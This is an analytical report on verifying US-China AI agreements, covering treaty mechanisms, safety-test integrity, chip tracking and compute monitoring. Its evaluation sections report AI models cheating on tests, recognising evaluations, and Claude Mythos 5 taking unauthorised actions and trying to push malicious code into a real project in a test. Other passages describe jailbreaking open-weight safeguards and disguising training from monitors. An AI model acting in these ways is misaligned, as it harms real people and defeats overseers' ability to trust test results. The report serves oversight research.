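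To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where people from restricted fields work, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to follow many of them. They acknowledge that a few people with ordinary computers could be much harder to detect. This is a serious gap, because a group that small might be able to discover a more efficient method.

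### Who would decide

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would coordinate monitoring and could tighten the thresholds immediately in an emergency. Such a change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

Either country could ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a site where it suspected a breach. Once the Council approved, the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year. But approval requires consensus, and the draft does not exclude the suspected country from the vote, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own site. The other country would then have to rely on routine monitoring, whistleblowers and its own intelligence services. A refusal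 would itself be suspicious, but it would not show what was in the building.

A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable all its declared clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. A government that wanted to leave in order to build more powerful AI would have little reason to comply.

### States that stay outside

Scher and colleagues think that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up. So they want nearly every state to join an agreement. States would normally have to join before members would sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status complicates membership. It could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for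 its nuclear facilities.

If a state nevertheless tried to build superintelligence, any member could take "Protective Actions" against it, including sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Members would normally try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council first, but an emergency could justify skipping those steps. Members would promise not to retaliate against a proportionate attack, and the Council would review it afterwards. The same article applies to members that break the rules, including the United States and China.

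A treaty cannot take away the rights of a country that has not joined it, so a non-member would have good reason to treat such a strike as an act of war. The draft appeals to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", but training a model is not obviously an armed attack. Scher and colleagues say they are not well versed in international law.

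### How the draft has aged

Scher and colleagues acknowledged that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead and risking leaks of secrets to inspectors. They also wrote that the political will for it did not exist and that it would work less well the longer governments waited.

The draft lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption has already weakened. By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). IFP describes an open-ended AI safety research project in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 per cent and two human researchers improved it by 23 per cent. Scher and colleagues had warned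 that once models could substantially automate AI development, governments would need to control their use as well as their training. A monitor would then have to know what people were asking a model to do, which is far more intrusive than measuring how much compute a training run uses.

They do not expect governments to adopt the treaty in one step. They suggest that the two leaders begin with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Secure communication channels, confidential annual disclosures about powerful systems and notice of large training runs would follow, and binding limits would come only after that. By December 2026 Washington and Beijing had agreed on the incident channel, but neither had announced any of those disclosures or a promise about cyberattacks.

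The table sorts the proposals by what the two countries would promise to tell each other, to test and to limit.

| Proposal | Tell | Test | Limit | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Methods for testing models and reducing risks | No duty | None | None needed |
| Center for American Progress | Urgent warnings and safety research | Joint testing only as a topic for talks | Pacing only as a topic for talks | Needed to detect unreported incidents |
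| "Pacing the Frontier" | No specific duty | No specific duty | An option to slow down later | Tools to be developed |
| IFP | Plans for verification | Shared guidelines on managing risk | Thresholds that could become commitments | Prepared now, needed if thresholds bind |
| AI Futures Project | Research and use of compute | Time to establish that systems are safe | Superintelligence delayed to 2040 | Needed throughout |
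| Scher and colleagues | Chip clusters and medium-sized training runs | Tests of newly trained models on request | Bans on large training runs and some research | Needed throughout |

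## Checking that a safety test was honest

Suppose Washington and Beijing agree that developers must test every frontier model for hacking ability before release, and that each government will send the other the results. Some months later Beijing receives a short report that a new American model failed to break into the test network and that its developer will now release it. Before relying on this report, Chinese officials would have to confirm that:

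- both governments have the same danger in mind and apply the same pass mark
- the test measures that danger
- the model in the test is the one that customers will use
- the testers tried hard enough to bring out its abilities
- the reported result is true
- the model's safeguards will stay in place after release

A failure at any of these points could make the report worthless, even if everything else in it were correct.

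### The danger and the pass mark

The two governments already name some of the same dangers. China's AI Safety Governance Framework lists the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, and American agencies also worry about this misuse. The two governments would find it harder to agree on how capable an AI system must be in these areas to count as too dangerous.

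In July 2026 Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested whether Moonshot's Kimi K3 could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average but finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. It would pass under a rule about average performance and fail under a rule that a model must never succeed. A government that wanted its own company's model on the market would have a reason to prefer the first rule.

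The United States may be unable to reveal the test threshold it uses at home. Under an executive order of June 2026, security agencies are developing a classified test of cyber abilities to decide which models need government attention. Officials fear that publishing the threshold would reveal what they know about cyber attack and defence, so they would need a second threshold that they could show to Beijing.

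It is also unclear who would negotiate it. Asia Society argues that in both countries, the people who know how to test models are not the people with authority. CAISI has most of the American government's testing expertise but cannot block a release. China has no body clearly empowered to evaluate frontier models.

### What a test score measures

The network in the Kimi test had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path deliberately built in for the attack. A model that succeeds there can probably attack small, badly protected companies, but may well fail against a bank. Two governments could allow for this error because its direction is known: the test overstates what the model can do against well-defended networks.

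Cheating is harder to allow for. A model sometimes reaches the right answer by a shortcut the testers didn't intend, so its score overstates its skill. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber abilities. The security firm Irregular also found cheating by Z.ai's GLM-5.3 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Someone has to read the record of what the model did to discover cheating, so a foreign government would want these records as well as the score. But the records may contain company secrets or instructions for an attack.

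AISI and Anthropic recently found a way to share such records. After an Anthropic model misbehaved in one of AISI's tests, a few researchers on each side read the full records, while a larger group read versions without the sensitive parts. The United States and China could copy this arrangement, although each would worry far more about what the other side learned from the full records.

### Secret questions

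A good test question about biological weapons is dangerous because it has to cover the details that separate a working weapon from a failed one, so anyone who sees the question and its answer learns something useful. Cyber tests raise a similar problem if they use software flaws that nobody has fixed. If the United States gave China such a test, Chinese intelligence would learn which flaws the Americans knew about.

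The most sensitive American tests are secret for this reason. Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has worked with national laboratories to test in a Top Secret environment whether Anthropic's models provide help with nuclear and radiological weapons. The agency and Anthropic have also built a filter that detects dangerous nuclear requests, and they are sharing the method with other developers. American officials could similarly describe their testing methods to Beijing without revealing the questions. Chinese officials would understand the procedure but could not judge whether the questions were hard enough.

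Public tests have the opposite weakness. In ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, models try to attack 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Both governments could inspect the tasks and agree that they were fair, but a developer could also inspect them and train its model to do badly on those tasks.

Asia Society expects nuclear, biological and chemical risks to be the easiest subject for an early technical exchange, because neither government wants other countries or terrorists to acquire such weapons. Cyber tests are more awkward, since American officials accuse Chinese hackers of breaking into American critical infrastructure. This is unfortunate for verification, because the published tests of Chinese models have concentrated on cyber abilities.

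### The same model

A cryptographic fingerprint can show that two copies of a model are identical. A standard program reads the file of weights and computes a short string of characters from it, at almost no cost. Changing a single weight changes the string, and with a modern program nobody should be able to construct a different file that produces the same string. The developer would publish the fingerprint at the time of the test. If it later released the weights, anyone could download them and check whether their fingerprint matches the published one.

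Fingerprints are much less useful for closed models, because outsiders cannot see which file is running on the company's servers. The company could test one model and sell another. Even an honest company might have trouble proving that it sells the model it tested, since many developers compress their models to make them cheaper to run, and the compressed file has a different fingerprint. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes having a sealed computer compress the model and sign a statement linking the two fingerprints.

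The weights are also only part of what a customer uses. The same weights may achieve more with better tools, different instructions or more time to work on a problem. An agreement would have to record these settings along with the fingerprint and specify which changes require a new test. Companies change their products so often that a strict rule would require constant testing, but a loose one would let important changes go untested.

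### How hard the testers tried

A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers stopped early. AISI found that raising the limit on the compute a model may use during a test changes its measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and how fast AI appears to be improving. A government that wanted a model to pass could set a low limit and report the score truthfully.

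The two sides could agree in advance on how many tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, each attempt may use. In the Kimi test, UK AISI and CAISI allowed 100 million for each attempt on the network. They also switched off the safeguards of the American models used for comparison, so that refusals would not hide what those models could do. A protocol can specify both conditions, and records of the test can show whether the testers followed them.

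Testers' skill and enthusiasm are hard to specify. Good testers rewrite their instructions, build the model better tools and try again when it fails. They may do this less eagerly with a model their government wants released. The best remedy is probably to give the other side's testers a fixed period with the model, because they would have a strong incentive to find problems.

### Proving the reported result

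A government that could not send its own testers might still be able to rely on a sealed computer, which engineers call a trusted execution environment. Its processor hides data from the machine's owner and can certify which program it ran. An American developer would load its encrypted weights, and Chinese officials would load their encrypted questions. The computer would compute a digital fingerprint of each, run the test, and release the score in a signed statement that included the fingerprints, without revealing the questions to the developer or the weights to the officials.

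Sealed computers are ordinary commercial products, but safety tests that run inside them are still prototypes. The audit in *Attestable Audits* could run only on smaller, compressed models. The two governments would also have to agree on whose computer to use. *ZK-SR117* (2026), a proposal for auditing banks' lending models, points to the central weakness, that an examiner has to trust the manufacturer's signature. Its examples of sealed computers come from Intel, Amazon and Microsoft, so Chinese officials would have to believe that no American agency had obtained a way in. Americans would have the same doubt about a Chinese processor. The same problem arises on a larger scale when governments want chips to attest to training runs.

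A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a manufacturer. It shows mathematically that someone did a calculation correctly, without revealing the secret numbers used in it. The developer would first publish the fingerprint of the weights, then turn each step of the model's work into equations and produce a proof that a model with this fingerprint gave these answers. Researchers have already used this method to prove statistics about a model's accuracy and bias.

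These proofs take several orders of magnitude longer than running the model, according to *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025). Sealed computers took between 1.05 and 2.13 times as long as normal in experiments on two older image-recognition networks. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that zero-knowledge proofs still require too much computing to be practical for language models with tens of billions of weights. Frontier models are larger still. A developer could reduce the computing needed by proving only a random sample of the answers, but a hacking test may consist of one very long attempt whose outcome depends on a single step, which a sample could miss.

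Both techniques would show that a stated model earned a stated score on a stated test. The certificate would be just as valid if the test were too easy or the developer had trained the model to fail it.

A joint team could notice such things without new technology. American and British testers worked together on OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, before either model's release, and again on Kimi K3. The United States and China have no comparable arrangement. However, NIST, the American standards agency that includes CAISI, says CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for studying data and models without taking them from their owners.

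### Safeguards after release

The company that runs a closed model can weaken its safeguards the day after the test. Foreign testers could watch for this by opening ordinary accounts and sending the same forbidden requests every week. Those accounts would not give them access to versions for selected customers, which may have fewer safeguards.

The safeguards on an open-weight model may not matter at all. Researchers at Anthropic used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards, and succeeded between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic sells a competing product, so it had an interest in this result, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the experiment.

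Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. AISI reported in October 2026 that this approach worked in open-weight protein models, but that further training by a user might undo it. Testers should therefore assume that someone will remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and measure what the model can do without them.

### Models that recognise tests

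All these methods depend on the model behaving the same way in a test as in use. This is their weakest assumption, because models can often distinguish a test from real use, and neither a fingerprint nor a signed result would show that a model had behaved well only because it recognised the test.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 AI models recognise tests. It asked them to classify 746 records of AI sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use. A model's score is roughly the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random ordinary session, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three American companies did better than its predecessors. The top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, is already several generations old, so today's models may well score higher.

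This experiment measured what models can do when asked. They might not think about tests unprompted, or might not act on the thought, and they could also lie in their answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises research on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, and the results are mixed. In some experiments, researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it more or less aware of being tested, and its behaviour changed, though not always in the same direction. But when Knecht and colleagues added or removed remarks about testing in the written reasoning of open-weight models, the models' answers hardly changed. Other work suggests that knowledge about tests can make a model behave better even if it never mentions them, so testers cannot rule this out by reading its reasoning.

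UK AISI has unusually detailed evidence because one of its tests went wrong. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with access to the real internet and the model's cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a real software project, whose maintainer it described as a simulated character. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) notes that no real-world harm resulted.

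In October AISI published a replay of the incident in a simulation without internet access. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, returned the model to the moment before the attack and edited its notes on the work so far. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. As the evidence grew, the model more often said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. But when allowed to continue its task, it attacked in every run. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it usually stopped, but still attacked in three of 25 runs. A safety test that relied on asking the model questions would have been badly misleading.

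Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
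| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's models newer than Mythos 5 behaved far better, but they also much more often suspected that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. AISI could not tell whether the improvement came from better training, better recognition of tests, or both. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation. OpenAI and Apollo Research had earlier run into the same problem when training models to stop acting covertly, which reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation.

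Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence of a problem. This seems right, since Mythos 5 also believed that its target was simulated, but was wrong.

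A government can learn more from bad results in the other side's report than from good ones. A model that breaks into the test network has shown that it can do so, unless it cheated, whereas one that holds back may be safe or may have noticed that it was being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes an audit that ends in a claim limited to the test conditions instead of a general score. Li and colleagues want testers to publish, alongside the results, how recognisable each test was. Both proposals would make reports more honest but give the other government less to rely on.

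More realistic tests would help, though they are hard to build. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which an AI agent worked in an isolated environment on AISI's research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name and worked out who one of the human operators was. An agent that can do this might also notice that a foreign government is testing it.

Testers may sometimes have no result to report. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test. An agreement would need a rule on whether such a model can be released. Blocking release might mean that the models best at recognising tests never reach the market, but allowing it would make the duty to test weakest for the models that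 are hardest to assess.

### Testing the other side's models without asking

American officials can examine most leading Chinese models without China's permission, because the developers publish the weights. CAISI has done so repeatedly. In 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. The American models did better in nearly every category, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

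The joint test of Kimi K3 found that it was far behind the best American models in hacking ability. The best American models took full control of the target software in 20 of the 41 ExploitBench tasks on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. In the simulated company network, the most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, 11.5 steps further than Kimi K3. In September 2026, CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 and called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations.

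Beijing has grounds to distrust these evaluations. When NIST announced the 2025 results, it quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Two of the three DeepSeek models were also months older than GPT-5, one of the American models tested. According to Asia Society, officials reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to pause publishing its model evaluations, yet its reports on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 appeared in July and September. Beijing will not see CAISI as neutral if it publishes the weaknesses of Chinese models while the US government keeps other results private.

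The measurements can also be disputed. CAISI's overall cyber score for Kimi K3 is based on ExploitBench alone, so it has a wide margin of error. CAISI also put DeepSeek V4 Pro further behind than AISI did, partly because CAISI's figure covers general abilities while AISI's covers only cyber abilities.

Because the weights are public, others can check the American findings. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 and found that it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to write attack code was more than double that of the previous version, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) reported. Neither result depends on trusting CAISI,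 and Chinese researchers can run the same tests themselves.

China has no such access to closed American models. Its testers could at best use them as customers, with the safeguards on. If a model refused a request, they would learn something about the safeguards but nothing about what the model could do without them. They also could not take a fingerprint of the weights. The Kimi test gives some idea of the difficulty. AISI and CAISI published it four days before the promised release of the weights, and they could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted.

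A testing duty that relied on each side's existing access would therefore suit Washington much better than Beijing. China could reasonably ask to test American models on a sealed computer, or for a third country to test both sides' models. China could also encourage its companies to stop publishing weights, which would end the American advantage and leave both governments knowing less.

### Joint testing exercises

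Several governments in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, have practised testing models together. China is not a member. The United States is, but it did not take part in either of the two exercises the network published in 2025.

The earlier of these examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part (Australian Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The same three countries led the next exercise, in July, which tested agents, AI systems that can plan and carry out tasks with tools. Its subjects included leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (Australian Department of Industry,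 *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025).

AISI reported that agents behaved safely in about 40 per cent of the English tests. One model reached 57 per cent in its best language, and another only 35 per cent. In the earlier exercise, where models held conversations instead of carrying out tasks, some pass rates reached 99 per cent. AISI warns that the two exercises used different models and topics, and fairly little data. Still, American testers working in English and Chinese testers working in Chinese could easily get different scores for the same model without anyone cheating.

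These exercises were easier than a test between rivals would be, because the participants were on good terms and no company's release depended on the outcome. But Washington and Beijing could use the same format for the exchange of testing practices that Bessent has proposed. Each could download the same open-weight model, confirm by its fingerprint that they had identical files, and run the same harmless set of tasks. Any difference in the scores would then come from chance or from how the testers worked, and the two sides could look for the cause without revealing secrets.

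## Checking that a limit on training is kept

An inspector cannot tell from a model's weights how many operations it took to produce them. A government that wants to check a limit on training must therefore find out how many chips the other country has, where they are and what they have been calculating. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out a design that many later proposals build on. Chips would record their own work, companies would keep the evidence needed to explain those records, and governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

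*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking what a country declares from looking for what it has not declared. A company could lie about a declared training run, carry out a secret run in a known data centre, or build a data centre that nobody knows about. It needs to succeed at only one of these, so a checking system is about as strong as its weakest part. The paper describes six sources of evidence: security features inside chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. Baker and colleagues expect companies to be able to evade the technical ones until researchers solve several open problems, but whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin with little preparation.

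### How many chips a large run needs

The size of a training run follows from a multiplication:

operations = chips × operations per second × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

Suppose the two countries set the limit at 10²⁶ operations, and a company wants to reach it in 90 days. Each of its chips can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100, but runs at 40 per cent of that speed because it spends much of its time waiting for data. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so each chip performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations, and the company needs about 32,000 chips. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the site uses about 45 megawatts.

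The company could also use fewer chips for longer. With 10,000 chips, the same run would last about 290 days and draw about 14 megawatts. A visit during any one month would show only part of the run, so monitors would need records covering most of a year.

### Counting chips from the factory

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all the processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies make that memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Monitors at these companies' factories could record each chip's serial number and track the chip to a declared data centre. This would catch a company that bought more chips than it declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that such tracking would be enough to control new chips today if production were also halted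 at any factory that monitors cannot track. This approach needs little new technology, but it does need cooperation from the governments of the countries where the factories are.

Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner, and the remaining 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If those chips were as fast as the ones in the example, they could support about 30 such runs at once, though presumably their owners are scattered and most have nothing to hide.

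Chinese-made chips add to the uncertainty because American and Taiwanese sales records do not include them. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that anyone could hide factories for the most advanced chips in the next few years, because they are too large and complex. But a known factory can still make more chips than it reports. Beijing would have to let monitors count chips inside its factories, or Washington would have to estimate their output from outside.

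### Checking where a chip is

A register of chips becomes inaccurate when someone moves them. To check a chip's location remotely, a server at a known place sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware, and the server measures how long the answer takes. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away than it is, but cannot make it seem nearer.

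*5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for locating chips over 5G mobile networks, describes such timing checks as the state of the art. Nvidia's current attestation service confirms which firmware (built-in control software) a chip is running, but not where the chip is. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), manufacturers could add timing checks through a firmware update. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates the software version as feasible in the near term, but says a strongly tamper-resistant hardware version still needs research. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

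These location checks are better at showing that a chip has left a region than at placing it in a particular building. To confirm that a chip was still in a declared data centre near Beijing, American monitors would need a server they trusted close to that site. They would also have to rely on the owner being unable to extract the chip's secret key, since another device could use a stolen key to answer from anywhere. Even a perfect location check would not show what the chip is calculating.

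### Recording what the chips do

In Shavit's design, the chips keep that record themselves. During a training run, each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory. At random moments, on average once every ten days in his example, the firmware would copy those weights to the company's storage and save a cryptographic fingerprint of the copy. The timing has to be random because an owner who could predict it might briefly load different weights. Later, an inspector who finds the fingerprint can ask the company for the matching copy and an account of the run that produced it.

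An owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, so inspectors would have to examine some chips for signs of tampering. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit found no straightforward way to tell which jobs should leave a record. He concluded that some chips would have to be exempt at first, and the guarantee would not cover those. The scheme also needs protected monitoring firmware, which does not exist yet, according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026).

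Some researchers would put the control into a separate component. In one version, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a small extra processor sits with the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. All data to and from the chip would pass through this processor, so it could check that the agreed rules were being followed and enforce them. One component is easier to protect than many, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that it also creates a single point of failure. The United States and China would both have to trust the processor's manufacturer, as they would with sealed computers used for safety tests.

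*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to monitor a data centre without a processor that both sides trust. A device on the cables between the data centre and the outside world would record a fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves. Splitters in the optical fibre would let the operator see everything the device sends to the monitor, so neither side would have to trust the other's equipment. The monitor could later pick fingerprints at random and require the operator to submit the original data to a secure checking facility. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one.

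The device would detect a company's attempt to send a secretly trained model out through the network, but it would not prevent the training itself. Someone could also carry the weights out on a disk, so the site would need guards or cameras as well. Cankaya and colleagues have published only a design so far. They estimate that a small engineering team could build a demonstration in a few months.

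The design builds on a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *Verification for International AI Governance*, which proposed "digital perimeters" to record a cluster's traffic. In Koopmanschap and Barten's classification, the report combines technical monitoring with on-site inspectors, cameras, inspections at chip factories, a register of chip locations and protection for whistleblowers. The combination makes sense because the technical tools can miss violations. A camera would catch someone carrying out a disk, which a network tap could not, and an employee might know about a secret project that left no suspicious record.

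### What a power meter can show

Chips use electricity whenever they calculate, and an inspector can measure that use without trusting the chip or its software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took readings while it trained models, ran models and did work unrelated to AI. Their software identified the type of work correctly 97 per cent of the time from five seconds of data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the training software adjusted the model's weights at the end of each step.

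They then tried to disguise training in four ways, and tested whether software that had learned from three of the disguises could catch the fourth. It caught three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. The exception was a method that changes only a small part of a model's weights and mixes those changes with ordinary use. The software caught it between 48 and 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model, or at least 98 per cent after the researchers added a rule that looked for the dip. The disguises slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent, so a cheater would have needed more time or more chips. These results are good, but they come from one chip, and the method requires a probe on the hardware and probably a permanent monitoring presence at the site.

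A meter for a whole building is easier to install but also easier to fool. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes five loads that rose and fell in a rhythm similar to training, including a stream of user requests arriving at regular intervals, and all five were misclassified as training. An operator could run such loads as decoys, causing so many false alarms that inspectors stopped taking alarms seriously.

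Estimating the amount of calculation from electricity use is harder than recognising its type, because the energy used per operation varies. A company could do its declared work efficiently, let inspectors assume that the work took more energy, and use the difference for secret work. Kimpson and colleagues measured the possible variation on Nvidia's older A100 chips. Their upper bound on the work that could be hidden from inspectors with a perfect meter was 116 per cent of the machine's capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because the hidden work may use simpler numbers, which the chip processes faster. They also constructed a cheating schedule that hid at least 41 per cent.

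If inspectors could also rerun the declared work and hold the operator to several other restrictions, the hidden share would fall to at most 5.9 per cent of full capacity. In the 32,000-chip example, that would still allow up to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ hidden operations over 90 days. With these checks, a power meter could therefore help verify a limit of 10²⁶ operations, but a smaller run that might also matter could go undetected.

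### Sampling chips and recomputing part of a run

Inspectors do not need to examine every chip, because a large run leaves traces on many of them. Suppose a share *q* of all chips took part in a forbidden run and saved a fingerprint of it. An inspector who picks one chip at random misses the run with probability 1 − *q*. The chance that *s* inspections all miss it is (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself *s* times. For a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one trace, the inspector needs:

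*s* = log(0.1) / log(1 − *q*)

By Shavit's figures, a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations completed in 30 days would occupy about 49,000 H100s. If the world had ten million such chips, about one in 200 would have taken part, and nearly all of those would have saved a fingerprint. Inspectors would have to examine about 490 chips a month, or 6,000 a year. Shavit assumes that one person could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so six inspectors would be enough. The world now has about twice as many chips, so the number of inspectors would roughly double.

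Inspectors must examine many more chips to catch smaller runs. Shavit calculated that they would need to examine 232,000 chips a year to catch a run of 10²⁵ operations on chips three times as fast. That would take about 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Shavit's guarantee covers only runs that reach twice the limit, because a chip might not save an incriminating fingerprint just after a run passes the limit. Governments could compensate by setting the inspectors' target below the legal limit.

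A fingerprint links a chip to a run, but inspectors must still find out what that run involved. The company would keep a transcript containing the training data, the settings and copies of the weights saved at intervals. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so inspectors would choose a few intervals at random. For each one, they would load the saved weights, repeat the calculation and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. In the example, repeating 1 per cent of the run would take about 320 chips for 90 days.

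Recomputed results rarely match the originals exactly, because different hardware can round numbers differently. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore uses fingerprints to check whether anyone has altered the stored records, but only requires the recomputed numbers to agree within a set tolerance. *OVIG* (2026) applies a similar method to the training that follows a model's first large run. To check this later training, the checker needs both the weights and a running record that the training software uses to set the size of its next adjustments. A company might tamper with that record, and *OVIG* does not address such attacks.

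Recomputation would catch a company that declared a harmless run and carried out a different one. It could fail if the company invented data or code that reproduced the right weights in the sampled intervals. Baker and colleagues list tests for such forgeries among the unsolved problems. The checks would also have to run on computers that both sides had secured, because a transcript contains many of a company's most valuable secrets. In August 2026 IFP judged that these spot checks, chip-based monitoring and data centre meters were all immature. By an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide were working on such technology. IFP suggested a competition in which teams would receive small clusters and mock agreements, with prizes for cheating undetected.

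AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic about what governments could do now. It argues that inspectors working alongside staff, with access to hardware, research projects and digital records, could make it extremely difficult to carry out an unapproved training run unnoticed. This is plausible for known data centres, at least for very large runs. If inspectors there cannot tell what some chips are doing, the operator can switch them off as a crude fallback, and anyone can check that they stay off. These measures do not help with a building that the inspectors do not know about.

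### Searching for undeclared sites

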